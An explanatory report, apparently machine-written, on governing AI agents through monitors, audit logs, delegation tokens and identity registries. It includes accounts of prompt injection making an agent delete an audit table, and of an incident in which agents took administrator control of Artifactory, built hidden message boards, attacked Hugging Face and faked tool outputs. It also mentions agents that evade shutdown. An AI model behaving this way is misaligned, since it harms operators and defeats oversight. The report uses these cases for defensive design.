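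### The monitor as the control, or the log as evidence

The first argument for relying on the monitor is that a record can't stop an action. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to output a database command that reads the user table and then deletes a table called `audit_log`. A tool that only records calls would note the deletion after the agent had attempted it, and the tool's records might have been in the deleted table.

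AEGIS checks each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a suite that its developers had assembled from known techniques. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all 6 were database queries containing "or". The median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds per call. The suite doesn't show how AEGIS would handle unfamiliar attacks, and AEGIS doesn't check calls that bypass the software it is built into.

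On this view the furniture maker still needs a log, for finding faults and answering questions, but an ordinary file on a machine that the agent can't reach is enough. The managers can ask their own administrator whether anyone has edited it. Yuan and colleagues don't claim that an ordinary file is enough, and AEGIS also signs and chains its records.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue for cryptographic evidence. They accept that ordinary logs are adequate for debugging, but note that in a dispute, the party whose conduct is in question wrote the log, stores it and displays it. Their company, Aurite AI, has built a system that chains and signs a record of each decision, using a key that never leaves a key-management service. Customers can export the records and check them with an independent tool.

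But Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite and re-sign the history, and that only someone with an earlier export could detect the change. The system runs only in private pilots, and they report no measured outcomes.

### Harms that can't be undone and harms that build up

How far a log can replace a monitor depends partly on how long the company has to react. If the agent queues a €48,000 payment to a stranger at noon, a clerk who reads the log at four can cancel it before the evening payment run. After the run, the money is probably gone. An email containing the customer list cannot be recalled once sent, so only a check beforehand can help. A company can make some actions reversible by delaying them, as the evening run does, but somebody then has to read the log before the delay ends.

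Other harms consist entirely of permitted steps. Suppose 3 percent of every invoice from a registered supplier is for timber that never arrived. The monitor releases each payment because the purchase order covers it. The company loses €144 on an invoice for €4,800, and €5,760 after forty such invoices. Comparing the payment log with the delivery records would show the pattern.

Something similar happened before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began in May 2026 to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, the service from which they downloaded software packages. They used credentials that OpenAI had given them and didn't exploit a vulnerability. In July, agents built a new message board there out of directory names. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning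 and collaboration* (2026) that agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to create these directories. Roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. A monitor that judged each request separately would have registered only that an agent was creating a directory.

A record of such a pattern helps only if somebody acts on it. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took that installation offline, blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The new message board appeared the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible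 for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Tamper-evident logs would not have changed any of these events.

A check before each action might have done more. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI later tested this mode on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The experiments were preliminary, and they can't show what the agents would have tried after a refusal.

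### When the monitor needs the log

A monitor with a memory can block some harms that build up over many steps. AEGIS, for example, limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, and it can keep that count itself. A monitor would need the log as an input if a rule depended on events that are no longer in its memory or that it never recorded. To enforce a limit of €60,000 per supplier per quarter, it would need records of up to three months of payments, including those made before it last restarted.

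Rules about the combined actions of several agents also need a shared record. If each agent is limited to 100 requests a minute, 1,200 agents could together make 120,000 a minute without any of them exceeding the limit. To limit the total, the monitors would have to pool their counts.

If the monitor relies on the log to decide whether to allow a payment, a false entry could release money, so hash chaining is useful even if no outsider ever sees the log. The monitor can keep the latest hash in its own protected memory, recompute the chain whenever it reads the log, and refuse the payment if the hashes differ. The company then has to trust the machine that stores the entries only to keep them available.

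### What investigators could reconstruct in July 2026

Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attacker did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later account that the company had recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. These came from the agent's own logs on an outside code sandbox it had used, which a more careful attacker might have deleted.

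The agents' reason for attacking wasn't clear from the record of their actions. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions. METR read the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many already believed that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive METR described.

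The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. The companies didn't need cryptographic logs for this, because each had records that the other had no part in writing and neither had a reason to invent a match.

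METR's three investigators (two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research) then spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. The table lists the main gaps in this evidence and what would probably have closed them.

| Gap | What METR could establish | Probable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no time for each action | Estimated times, using a method checked against 20 exact ones from OpenAI | A recorder that adds the time to every entry |
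| Most transcripts lacked small parts, often because a container had been reset | A bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board was present | A log store that resets don't affect |
| At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls | The fakes it found were small, obvious tests, but there may have been others | A recorder that agents can't reach |
| Agents might have edited the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July | Material changes were unlikely but possible | An earlier copy, or checkpoints held elsewhere |

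METR estimated how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. The insurer could compare the log with the bank statement in the same way. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, even though parts of their transcripts were missing.

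Only the last gap in the table concerns changes to a stored record, and an ordinary copy on a separate system would have closed that one too. Some agents faked tool calls by breaking out of their container and replacing part of the system that runs those calls. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits, but the output is "SPOOFTEST" and arrives immediately. Signing and chaining that transcript would only have preserved the false output.

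OpenAI and METR describe the effect of this tampering differently. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and it guessed that a grader would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may mean that nobody changed an entry after it was stored, or it may mean other logs. Neither report makes this clear. However, the transcript recorded the agents setting up the fakes, so a careful reader could tell where to start distrusting it.

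METR also had to rely on OpenAI for the evidence. OpenAI selected the transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them. METR noticed no sign of redaction and praised OpenAI's openness, but its investigators couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. If OpenAI had withheld a transcript, METR would have had little chance of proving it.

### Four threats to the furniture maker

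The company needs the monitor and a separate log store that accepts entries only from the monitor to defend against a manipulated agent. An agent that can't reach the store can't edit it, so there would be no tampering by the agent for a hash chain to detect. In the AEGIS example, the audit table was at risk because the agent could send commands to the database that held it. Moving the table to a store the agent couldn't reach would have protected it.

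An intruder with the operator's privileges can switch off the monitor or rewrite its policy. Nothing inside the company then prevents a forbidden payment, though a limit at the bank still holds if those privileges can't change it. The company can still preserve the evidence recorded before the break-in by copying each log entry immediately to a store that the operator's administrators can add to but not alter. The store needs separate credentials and preferably a different administrator.

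If the intruder might also reach that store, an outside witness can reveal the tampering. But a checkpoint contains only a hash, so it can't restore a deleted entry. A company that wants to know what the intruder did needs a full copy of the log outside the intruder's reach.

A dishonest insider may be able to commit fraud using only the access they already have. A clerk could add a friend's business to the supplier register and approve its purchase orders, and the monitor would release the payments because they satisfy its rules. The company can require a second person to approve changes to the register. It can also log who made each change and have the log kept by someone who can neither edit the register nor approve orders. If one person does all these jobs, as may happen in a small company, the outside accountant should hold checkpoints of the log.

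Giving the agent its own login helps here too, because otherwise the clerk could make a payment and blame the agent.

The operator controls the monitor, the log store and the signing key, and may have a reason to mislead a regulator or customer. That regulator or customer therefore needs checkpoints that a witness received before the dispute began, and the bank's records to find any payments missing from the log. Attestation can add evidence of which monitor was running.

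An organisation that answers only to itself can therefore rely on a monitor and an ordinary log, provided that the log is separate. But few companies can be sure they will never have to answer to an auditor, an insurer or a court. It is sensible to start sending a hash of the log to an accountant every evening before anyone asks for it, because this takes little effort and cannot be done retroactively.

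### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act regulates logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
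- monitoring the system after it has gone on the market
- letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The article prescribes no format or particular fields. Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum of six months for keeping the logs.

These duties depend on what an agent is used for. An agent that filters job applications or scores people for credit falls under Annex III of the Act and is usually high-risk. The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them. Zhao reports that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

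Article 12 doesn't say that logs must be tamper-evident. A Help Net Security contributor, who is developing a tool that signs agents' logs, infers that they must be, arguing that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have altered it without anyone noticing. That inference is too strong, because a regulator can still check an ordinary log against a bank statement or a customer's records. The six-month rule does imply that logs must survive, which is a good reason to keep them where neither an agent nor a routine reset can delete them.

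*AI Identity Management System*, a September 2026 draft from an IETF working group, explicitly states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". The draft is work in progress and creates no legal duty. Zhao also points out that its list of minimum fields includes the action an agent requested but omits details such as the recipient. The furniture maker could therefore keep a tamper-evident log with every field on the list that still didn't show whom the agent had paid. In its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, the security organisation OWASP does ask for such details to be logged, though this guidance isn't legally binding.

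Two recent NIST drafts leave the question open. The July 2026 draft covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, and the August draft covers evaluation. Two logging standards were close to completion in September 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. Zhao had access to neither text, so it is not yet known whether they will require tamper-evidence.

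### The cheapest sufficient combination

The table assumes that the recorder is placed with the monitor, out of the agent's reach. A combination is sufficient if it blocks forbidden actions wherever the company still can and lets those who rely on the log detect later changes to it.

| Threat | Monitor | Separate log store | Outside witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated agent | Needed | Needed, with no route to it from the agent | Not needed |
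| Intruder with the operator's privileges | Needed, but the intruder can disable it, so payment limits must also be set at the bank | Needed, under credentials that the operator's administrators don't hold | Needed only if the intruder could also alter the store |
| Dishonest insider | Needed, with a second person approving changes to the register | Needed, run by someone who can't edit the register or approve orders | Needed only if the same person could also alter the store |
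| Operator with a reason to mislead outsiders | Still needed against the other threats, but proves nothing to outsiders | Not needed, because the operator would control it; an ordinary chained log is enough | Needed from the start, along with records that the operator doesn't write, such as bank statements |

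## What changes when agents act in open environments?

In a closed deployment, the furniture maker can stop any agent and read any record. Suppose the company also lets its invoice agent buy timber. An agent for a seller nobody at the company has heard of emails an offer of oak at a fifth below the usual price. The company can't stop the seller's agent, read its log or find out what instructions it has.

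### Who can act, and what trust rests on

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least common governance that binds any two of the agents involved.

| Tier | What two agents have in common | What trust rests on | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance (a closed deployment) | One organisation governs both | Provenance: the organisation knows each agent directly | That organisation, over everything |
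| Federated governance | Rules that their organisations agreed on or that a platform set | Mediation: the shared framework vouches for its members | Each organisation over its own agents, and the framework over what passes between them |
| Open environment | No shared authority | Verification, or nothing | Each organisation over its own agents; beyond that, only collective action |

The tier depends on what an organisation chooses to connect its agent to, not on how capable the agent is. A simple chat agent that answers anyone on the furniture maker's public website is in an open environment. If the agent answers only logged-in customers who have accepted the terms of use, and the company can rely on them to follow those terms, the deployment is federated.

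Suppose the company and the timber merchant both trade on a purchasing platform. An agreement binds the two companies, and shared infrastructure connects their agents. The agreement has to settle what words mean, because a field called "delivered" could mean that the timber has left the merchant's yard or has reached the furniture maker's. The infrastructure can enforce a message format, link every agent to a company, and keep a shared log in which each company commits to an account of its own agents' actions by signing it.

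The platform can also suspend an agent, halt trading when prices start moving together, or hold each deal for a day so that a person can cancel it. Neither company could do these things alone. In return, each company gives up some control. It cannot inspect the other's agent, and it cannot reverse a deal by itself once the other has shipped goods or paid a subcontractor.

An agent can also leave a governed platform without anyone at the company deciding it should. A seller's agent might send a link and propose continuing the negotiation elsewhere. If the invoice agent follows the link, it enters an open environment, where the platform's rules no longer protect it. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, in which a prompt injection created a new chat connection for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves. OpenClaw then accepted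 messages from the attacker's Telegram bot. The furniture maker can prevent this by having the monitor block every connection that isn't on a permitted list, including those the agent tries to open from a link in a message.

### The invoice agent meets a stranger

Little has changed on the furniture maker's side. The monitor still checks every email, order and payment that the invoice agent requests. It can also treat everything the seller's agent writes as untrusted.

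The company has no such view of the other side. The seller's agent may promise oak that doesn't exist or offer the same stock to five buyers. Someone may have hijacked the agent with hidden instructions. The furniture maker may not notice anything wrong until the timber fails to arrive.

Letting the invoice agent judge the seller's honesty instead would be unwise. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify hidden deceivers. Agents playing the deceivers won 70 percent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent people. In another experiment, adding one persuasive adversary to a group of debating agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Buying timber differs from these tests, but the results don't support releasing money on a model's judgment that an unfamiliar seller is honest.

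The company's current policy prevents the purchase anyway, because the agent may pay only accounts in the supplier register. To buy the oak, the company could have a clerk investigate the seller and add it to the register, but this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Or it could write an exception that lets the agent spend, for example, up to €500 with any one unregistered seller and up to €2,000 a month with all of them together. The monitor can enforce both limits without any information about the seller. Without the monthly limit, a thief using a hundred names could collect €500 under each, or €50,000 in total.

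### Lock the agent down or join a voluntary scheme

A company that decides to operate in the open has two options, according to Reid and colleagues, and they lead to opposite designs.

The company can limit what the agent can do by giving it only tools that can't do serious harm, a fixed procedure to follow, and a structured form for whatever it passes on. The invoice agent would read the seller's offer, enter the type of wood, quantity and price in the form, and queue it for a clerk. It couldn't order, pay or negotiate. Testers would then attack the system, once as a hostile seller and once as the agent's own model trying to get around its limits.

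This makes the agent much less useful. It saves some typing, but every bargain has to wait for the clerk. Companies seem willing to accept this. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces and financial firms, and found that agents that deal with outsiders were mostly tightly scoped. They also found it unclear what a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be good for in that role.

The other option is to keep a capable agent and take part in what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, in which there are several independent authorities and participants voluntarily adopt shared standards. The invoice agent would look for sellers that follow the same standards, verify that they do, check their records with earlier buyers, and then place an order itself.

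This keeps the agent flexible, but the company then depends on registries and reputation systems that it doesn't run and that are immature or don't exist yet. Sellers who don't join remain as unknown as before. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat even participants as untrusted, so the furniture maker would still need its spending limits.

### The owner of each resource has to check

The bank, the timber seller and the haulier have the same problem in reverse. They can't see the furniture maker's monitor, so they can't tell whether it is excellent, misconfigured or switched off. But each controls something the agent needs: the bank has the account, the seller has the stock, and the haulier has the lorries.

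Enforcement therefore shifts to whoever owns each resource. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to represent delegation in access-control systems, explains that this is practical because it is easier to constrain which resources an agent can use than to constrain everything it might do. The owner's check can also meet Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof, because the agent doesn't run on the owner's machine.

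Suppose the furniture maker lets its agent spend up to €20,000 this week on timber and transport. The agent buys oak, then asks a freight company's agent to arrange a lorry and pay the haulier up to €1,500 from the furniture maker's account. The bank receives a payment order from an agent that doesn't belong to the furniture maker. The bank has to establish who is asking, whether the furniture maker's authority extends to that agent, and whether the authority is still in force.

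For the identity check, *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) lists what a request should contain: the caller's identity, the intended recipient, a hash of the content, the time, a number used only once, and a proof such as a signature. If someone forwards the order to another bank, the recipient won't match. If someone changes €1,500 to €15,000, the hash won't match. If someone sends the order twice, the bank will recognise the number. These checks establish who sent the order, but not whether the sender may spend the money.

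### Authority that can only narrow

An agent can send proof of its authority with a request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes signed tokens that state which agent may use which resource, who granted the permission, and within what limits. An agent can pass on part of its permission by issuing another token tied to its own. The service receiving the request can check the resulting chain of tokens before it acts.

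In the example, the furniture maker signs the first token, and the bank already knows its key. The invoice agent signs the second token, for the freight agent. Let *S*<sub>0</sub> be the set of actions that the furniture maker permitted, and *S*<sub>i</sub> the set that remains after the *i*th delegation. The bank accepts an action *a* only if

*S*<sub>0</sub> ⊇ *S*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ … ⊇ *S*<sub>n</sub> and *a* ∈ *S*<sub>n</sub>.

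Each delegation can keep or reduce the permissions but never add to them. If the freight agent issues a token for €5,000, the bank rejects it, even though the furniture maker's own limit was €20,000. In AgentKernel, a single kernel enforces a similar rule for every agent. Here the agents share no kernel, so the bank needs evidence it can check itself.

*AIP* (2026), short for Agent Identity Protocol, records the whole delegation chain in one token. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming both parties and the purpose. A block that would widen any permission fails verification. When the work is finished, the last agent can add the cost and a hash of the result.

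Checking that one permission is narrower than another requires a way to compare them. Amounts are easy to compare, since €1,500 is less than €20,000. It is less clear whether "arrange transport" is narrower than "buy timber", and if the furniture maker hadn't mentioned transport, the bank would have had to guess. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a restriction helps only if it is meaningful to whoever verifies it. For example, the bank can enforce "up to €1,500, to this haulier", but it can't enforce "only if the oak is dry".

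Delegation chains that each narrow authority correctly can still exceed the original limit when added together. If the invoice agent gives twenty freight agents €1,500 each, every chain passes the test, but together the agents can spend €30,000. The bank therefore has to keep a running total of spending against the original €20,000. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that established delegation standards don't track what an agent has already done.

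The token should also name the payee. Otherwise a hidden instruction could make the freight agent request a €1,500 payment to an attacker's accomplice, and the chain would still be valid.

### Authority that is still in force

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase in which an agent acts on out-of-date authority. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The seller is another organisation, so the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

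*AgentCap* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, addresses this problem when it verifies a request. The verifier works back from the last token to the first, checking for each delegation that the signature is valid, the permissions narrowed, and nobody has revoked the token. All the tokens must be valid at the same moment, and the verifier never relies on the result of an earlier check.

Revocation is harder between strangers. The bank can check whether the furniture maker has withdrawn a token only if it knows where to look. Reid and colleagues point out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce its revocation. Current decentralised systems work around this by making credentials expire quickly. If the freight agent's token lasts an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour. But an agent that negotiates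 for three days then needs about 72 tokens, and it has to stop whenever it can't renew one.

Controls on how agents delegate permissions are mostly still new. OAuth, an established standard for letting one service act for a user at another, can record a chain of parties acting for one another, but according to *Bounded Agents*, it doesn't calculate and enforce narrower permissions at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that the newer proposals agree on narrowing permissions this way, but calls the agreement "a shared design intuition" among a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

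The proposals also differ on how to do it. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a rival protocol, objects that verifiers of AIP's chained tokens must run a Datalog engine. It also claims that AIP, which assumes a single issuer, fails to catch an operator that widens an agent's permissions. A rival's designers have a reason to look for such gaps, but the danger is realistic when several companies build, host and run the same agent.

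### Agents on machines their users control

Suppose a customer runs a shopping agent on his own computer, using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The agent came with a monitor that asks for approval before each purchase and blocks bulk email. The customer administers the computer, so he can delete the monitor, rewrite its policy, or retrain the model to refuse fewer requests. Unlike Anderson's monitor, which had to be safe from the programs it checked, this one would have to be safe from the computer's owner, and ordinary software can't provide that protection.

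If the customer used a model on a provider's servers, the provider could filter his requests or close his account, but nobody can do either when he uses a downloaded model.

Many people can already run agents in this way. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 similar projects, some of which isolate the agent much more strictly than others. It calls such agents useful but insecure by default. The agents read untrusted content, continue tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and often have access to the user's files and credentials.

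A monitor on an honest customer's computer can still protect him when a web page hijacks his agent, but the furniture maker's web shop can't rely on it. Online shops already treat web browsers this way. A customer can change the price shown on his screen, so the shop looks up the price on its server before charging him.

The customer could use attestation to show that his monitor is running. But like the furniture maker with a server in its own office, he could tamper with the hardware or run a second agent without a monitor. The shop could refuse agents without attestation, but they might then use the pages meant for people. Reid and colleagues note that a company can't force agents to declare themselves, and that capable agents increasingly defeat the CAPTCHA puzzles meant to keep them out.

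The user could also lose control of the agent. Reid and colleagues consider a future agent that can copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. In an open environment, nobody would have the authority to shut down every copy. An operator can reduce the risk beforehand by limiting the agent's spending and the number of copies, or by choosing a less capable model. However, the limits on spending and copies work only on machines where someone enforces them.

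Enforcement by resource owners also doesn't prevent harms that require no protected resource. An agent without a monitor could write a thousand convincing false invoices and email them to small companies. Each company would have to protect itself with its own mail filter and payment checks.

### What strangers can verify about each other

The furniture maker still has to decide whether to buy the oak. It could ask the seller for signed receipts, an attestation of the seller's software, or its record with other buyers.

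If the seller signs a receipt for the order, it can't later credibly deny having received the order. This helps in a dispute, but a dishonest seller can sign the receipt and never send the timber. Receipts from earlier business are hard to use for a buyer who hasn't dealt with the seller before. Under Sello, the protocol from *Notarized Agents*, only an agent's owner can read the receipts the agent collects, so the seller would have to disclose its own agent's receipts, and it could choose only the favorable ones.

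A service can also sign two receipts for a single event. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they are signed with the same key, concern the same token and action, and give the same time to the second. A service could evade this rule by changing the time on one receipt. Anyone checking a receipt must also know which key belongs to which service. Sello currently gets this information from a file signed by a single operator, an arrangement its designer describes as temporary.

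Attestation was useful to the insurer because the insurer had inspected the furniture maker's monitor. A hash of the timber seller's agent is useful to the furniture maker only if someone the furniture maker trusts has inspected that program, but the seller may reasonably want to keep its negotiating software secret. Even a perfect attestation also doesn't show that the seller has any oak.

Reputation is more relevant, because it concerns how the seller has treated other buyers. But a seller can fill fifty small orders honestly and then disappear with the payment for a large one. It can also escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that language models' summaries of reviews tend to give praise more weight than criticism.

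### One seller, many identities

A seller can also write its own reviews. When one party presents itself as many, security researchers call it a Sybil attack.

Suppose ten real customers have reviewed the oak seller and two were satisfied, so its approval is 20 percent. The seller then registers 90 agents, and each reports an excellent purchase. Now 92 of 100 reviews are positive. If the reputation system had a record that one person controlled all 90 agents and counted them as one reviewer, approval would be 3 out of 11, or 27 percent.

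Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how many identities a relatively small group of people can create. Reid and colleagues report that it had over 1.5 million agents, but that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals, the people on whose authority the agents acted. The figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, in which the security company Wiz describes a misconfigured database it found. The Institute for Security and Technology calculates in *Lessons from Moltbook* that this is about 88 agents per person.

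Moltbook's 1.5 million agents represented far fewer than 1.5 million independent voices, but that doesn't mean most of them were fraudulent. A person may have good reasons to run several agents, and a few people with enormous numbers of them could have raised the average. Some "agents" may also have been people. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that Moltbook could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or "just a human with a script".

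Genuine agents could also have been impersonated, because the exposed database contained about 1.5 million access tokens. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a token effectively proved an agent's identity, so a thief could have edited the agent's posts or inserted malicious instructions in its name. An agent's long, honest record is little reason to trust its posts if someone else can take over the account.

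Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and linking every agent to its principal. The usual ways of verifying a person, by official documents, phone numbers or credit cards, are hard to extend to everyone. Operators can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. A determined fraudster may still recruit real people to lend their names. Limits on total spending, like the furniture maker's €2,000 a month, work even when such fraud goes undetected.

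### Registries that others can corrupt

If the furniture maker relies on a shared registry to identify genuine sellers, a corrupt registry can list a thief as genuine. The registry is therefore part of the company's TCB under the removal test.

The same applies to registries of tools. Suppose the invoice agent uses a public service that reports timber prices. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an attacker adds a routine-looking update to such a tool. The tool still returns the correct data, but with hidden instructions that some agents follow and others pass on in their summaries. Organisations that have never dealt with one another could all be affected within hours. The example is hypothetical, but they also cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions were highly effective against agents.

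Publishers can sign their tools so agents can detect a substitute. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or has read the code. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP tools with evidence of AI authorship rose from 6 percent in early 2025 to 62 percent a year later. Many of those tools may be good, but new tools can appear faster than people can review them.

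If a poisoned tool spread, no operator could stop it everywhere. Each could remove the tool from its own registry, but Reid and colleagues find no arrangement for halting activity across platforms. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

OpenAgenet, or OAN, the system that Xu proposes, tries to limit the power of any one part of a registry. Registrars check new agents, a service called Root accepts or rejects them, and Discovery nodes answer searches. A committee decides who may run the Registrars and Discovery nodes, and a blockchain records its decisions. Each of these nodes counts as authorised only while it meets both parts of this condition:

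active governance state ∧ valid Root-issued credential

A suspended Registrar therefore can't keep using an old credential. The condition covers the nodes that run the system, but Root makes the final decision about each agent's identity. Xu acknowledges that a compromised Root or a captured committee could produce evidence that looks valid.

The furniture maker can still use such a registry safely if registration is only an additional requirement. The monitor would release a payment to a new seller only if the seller is registered and the payment is within the €500 and €2,000 limits. A corrupt registry could then register a thief but couldn't raise the limits. If registration exempted sellers from the limits, whoever controlled the registry could empty the account.

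### Identity infrastructure, platforms or staying out

Reid and colleagues see common identity infrastructure as a foundation for most other controls in open environments. Their model is Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. Agents have no equivalent. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have no incentive to do so for others, and self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to organise such a service, but none has done so.

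Such an issuer would make it easier to trace an agent to someone responsible and to count its owner only once, but it wouldn't show that the owner was honest. A website certificate has the same limit, because a fraudulent shop can obtain one.

A mediated platform offers the furniture maker more protection because, besides identifying the parties, it can withhold payment until the oak arrives, expel a dishonest seller, or order a refund. In effect, buyer and seller leave the open environment for a federated one. But the furniture maker then has to trust the platform, which may be insecure. Anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database, for example. Vendors may also adopt incompatible standards, which would make it hard for an agent built for one platform to trade on another.

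These are the parts that exist and those still missing:

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Payments that identify an agent as the buyer | In use. Mastercard's Agent Pay has let holders of some Australian bank cards authorise agents to buy since January, and the merchant and both banks can recognise the agent. Visa and Stripe have launched similar services |
| Standards for decentralised identifiers and signed credentials | Mature, but no widely trusted issuer for agents |
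| Recording who acts for whom with OAuth | Available, but without narrower permissions at each step |
| Token chains that can only narrow (AIP, AgentCap and others) | Proposals |
| OAN | Prototype and public pilot. It registered about 5,000 identities in 21 to 24 seconds on one computer, but its three example applications have no evidence from live runs |
| Receipts signed by the receiving service (Sello) | Working code, no adoption |
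| Reputation systems that resist both fabricated identities and a bias towards praise | None in use |

The strongest entry in the table is for payments, where banks and card networks already control the resource and have agreed on rules. For now, it is therefore sensible for the furniture maker to let the agent buy only through such a platform, and only fill in forms when it deals with anyone else. Voluntary identity schemes may later justify higher limits, but they don't yet provide enough evidence to replace limits altogether.

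The company could also keep its agent out of open settings. It would lose some bargains, but it would avoid negotiating with counterparties that it cannot verify or hold to account. For a small company with reliable suppliers, this may well be the best decision.

A company that stays out can still encounter other people's agents. Customers' agents can use its website, and a supplier may use an agent to send emails without disclosing it. Reid and colleagues warn that a service tested only with human customers may behave unexpectedly when agents start to use it. If the furniture maker switches off its own agent, its clerks will still need to check new bank details by phone before changing the supplier register.
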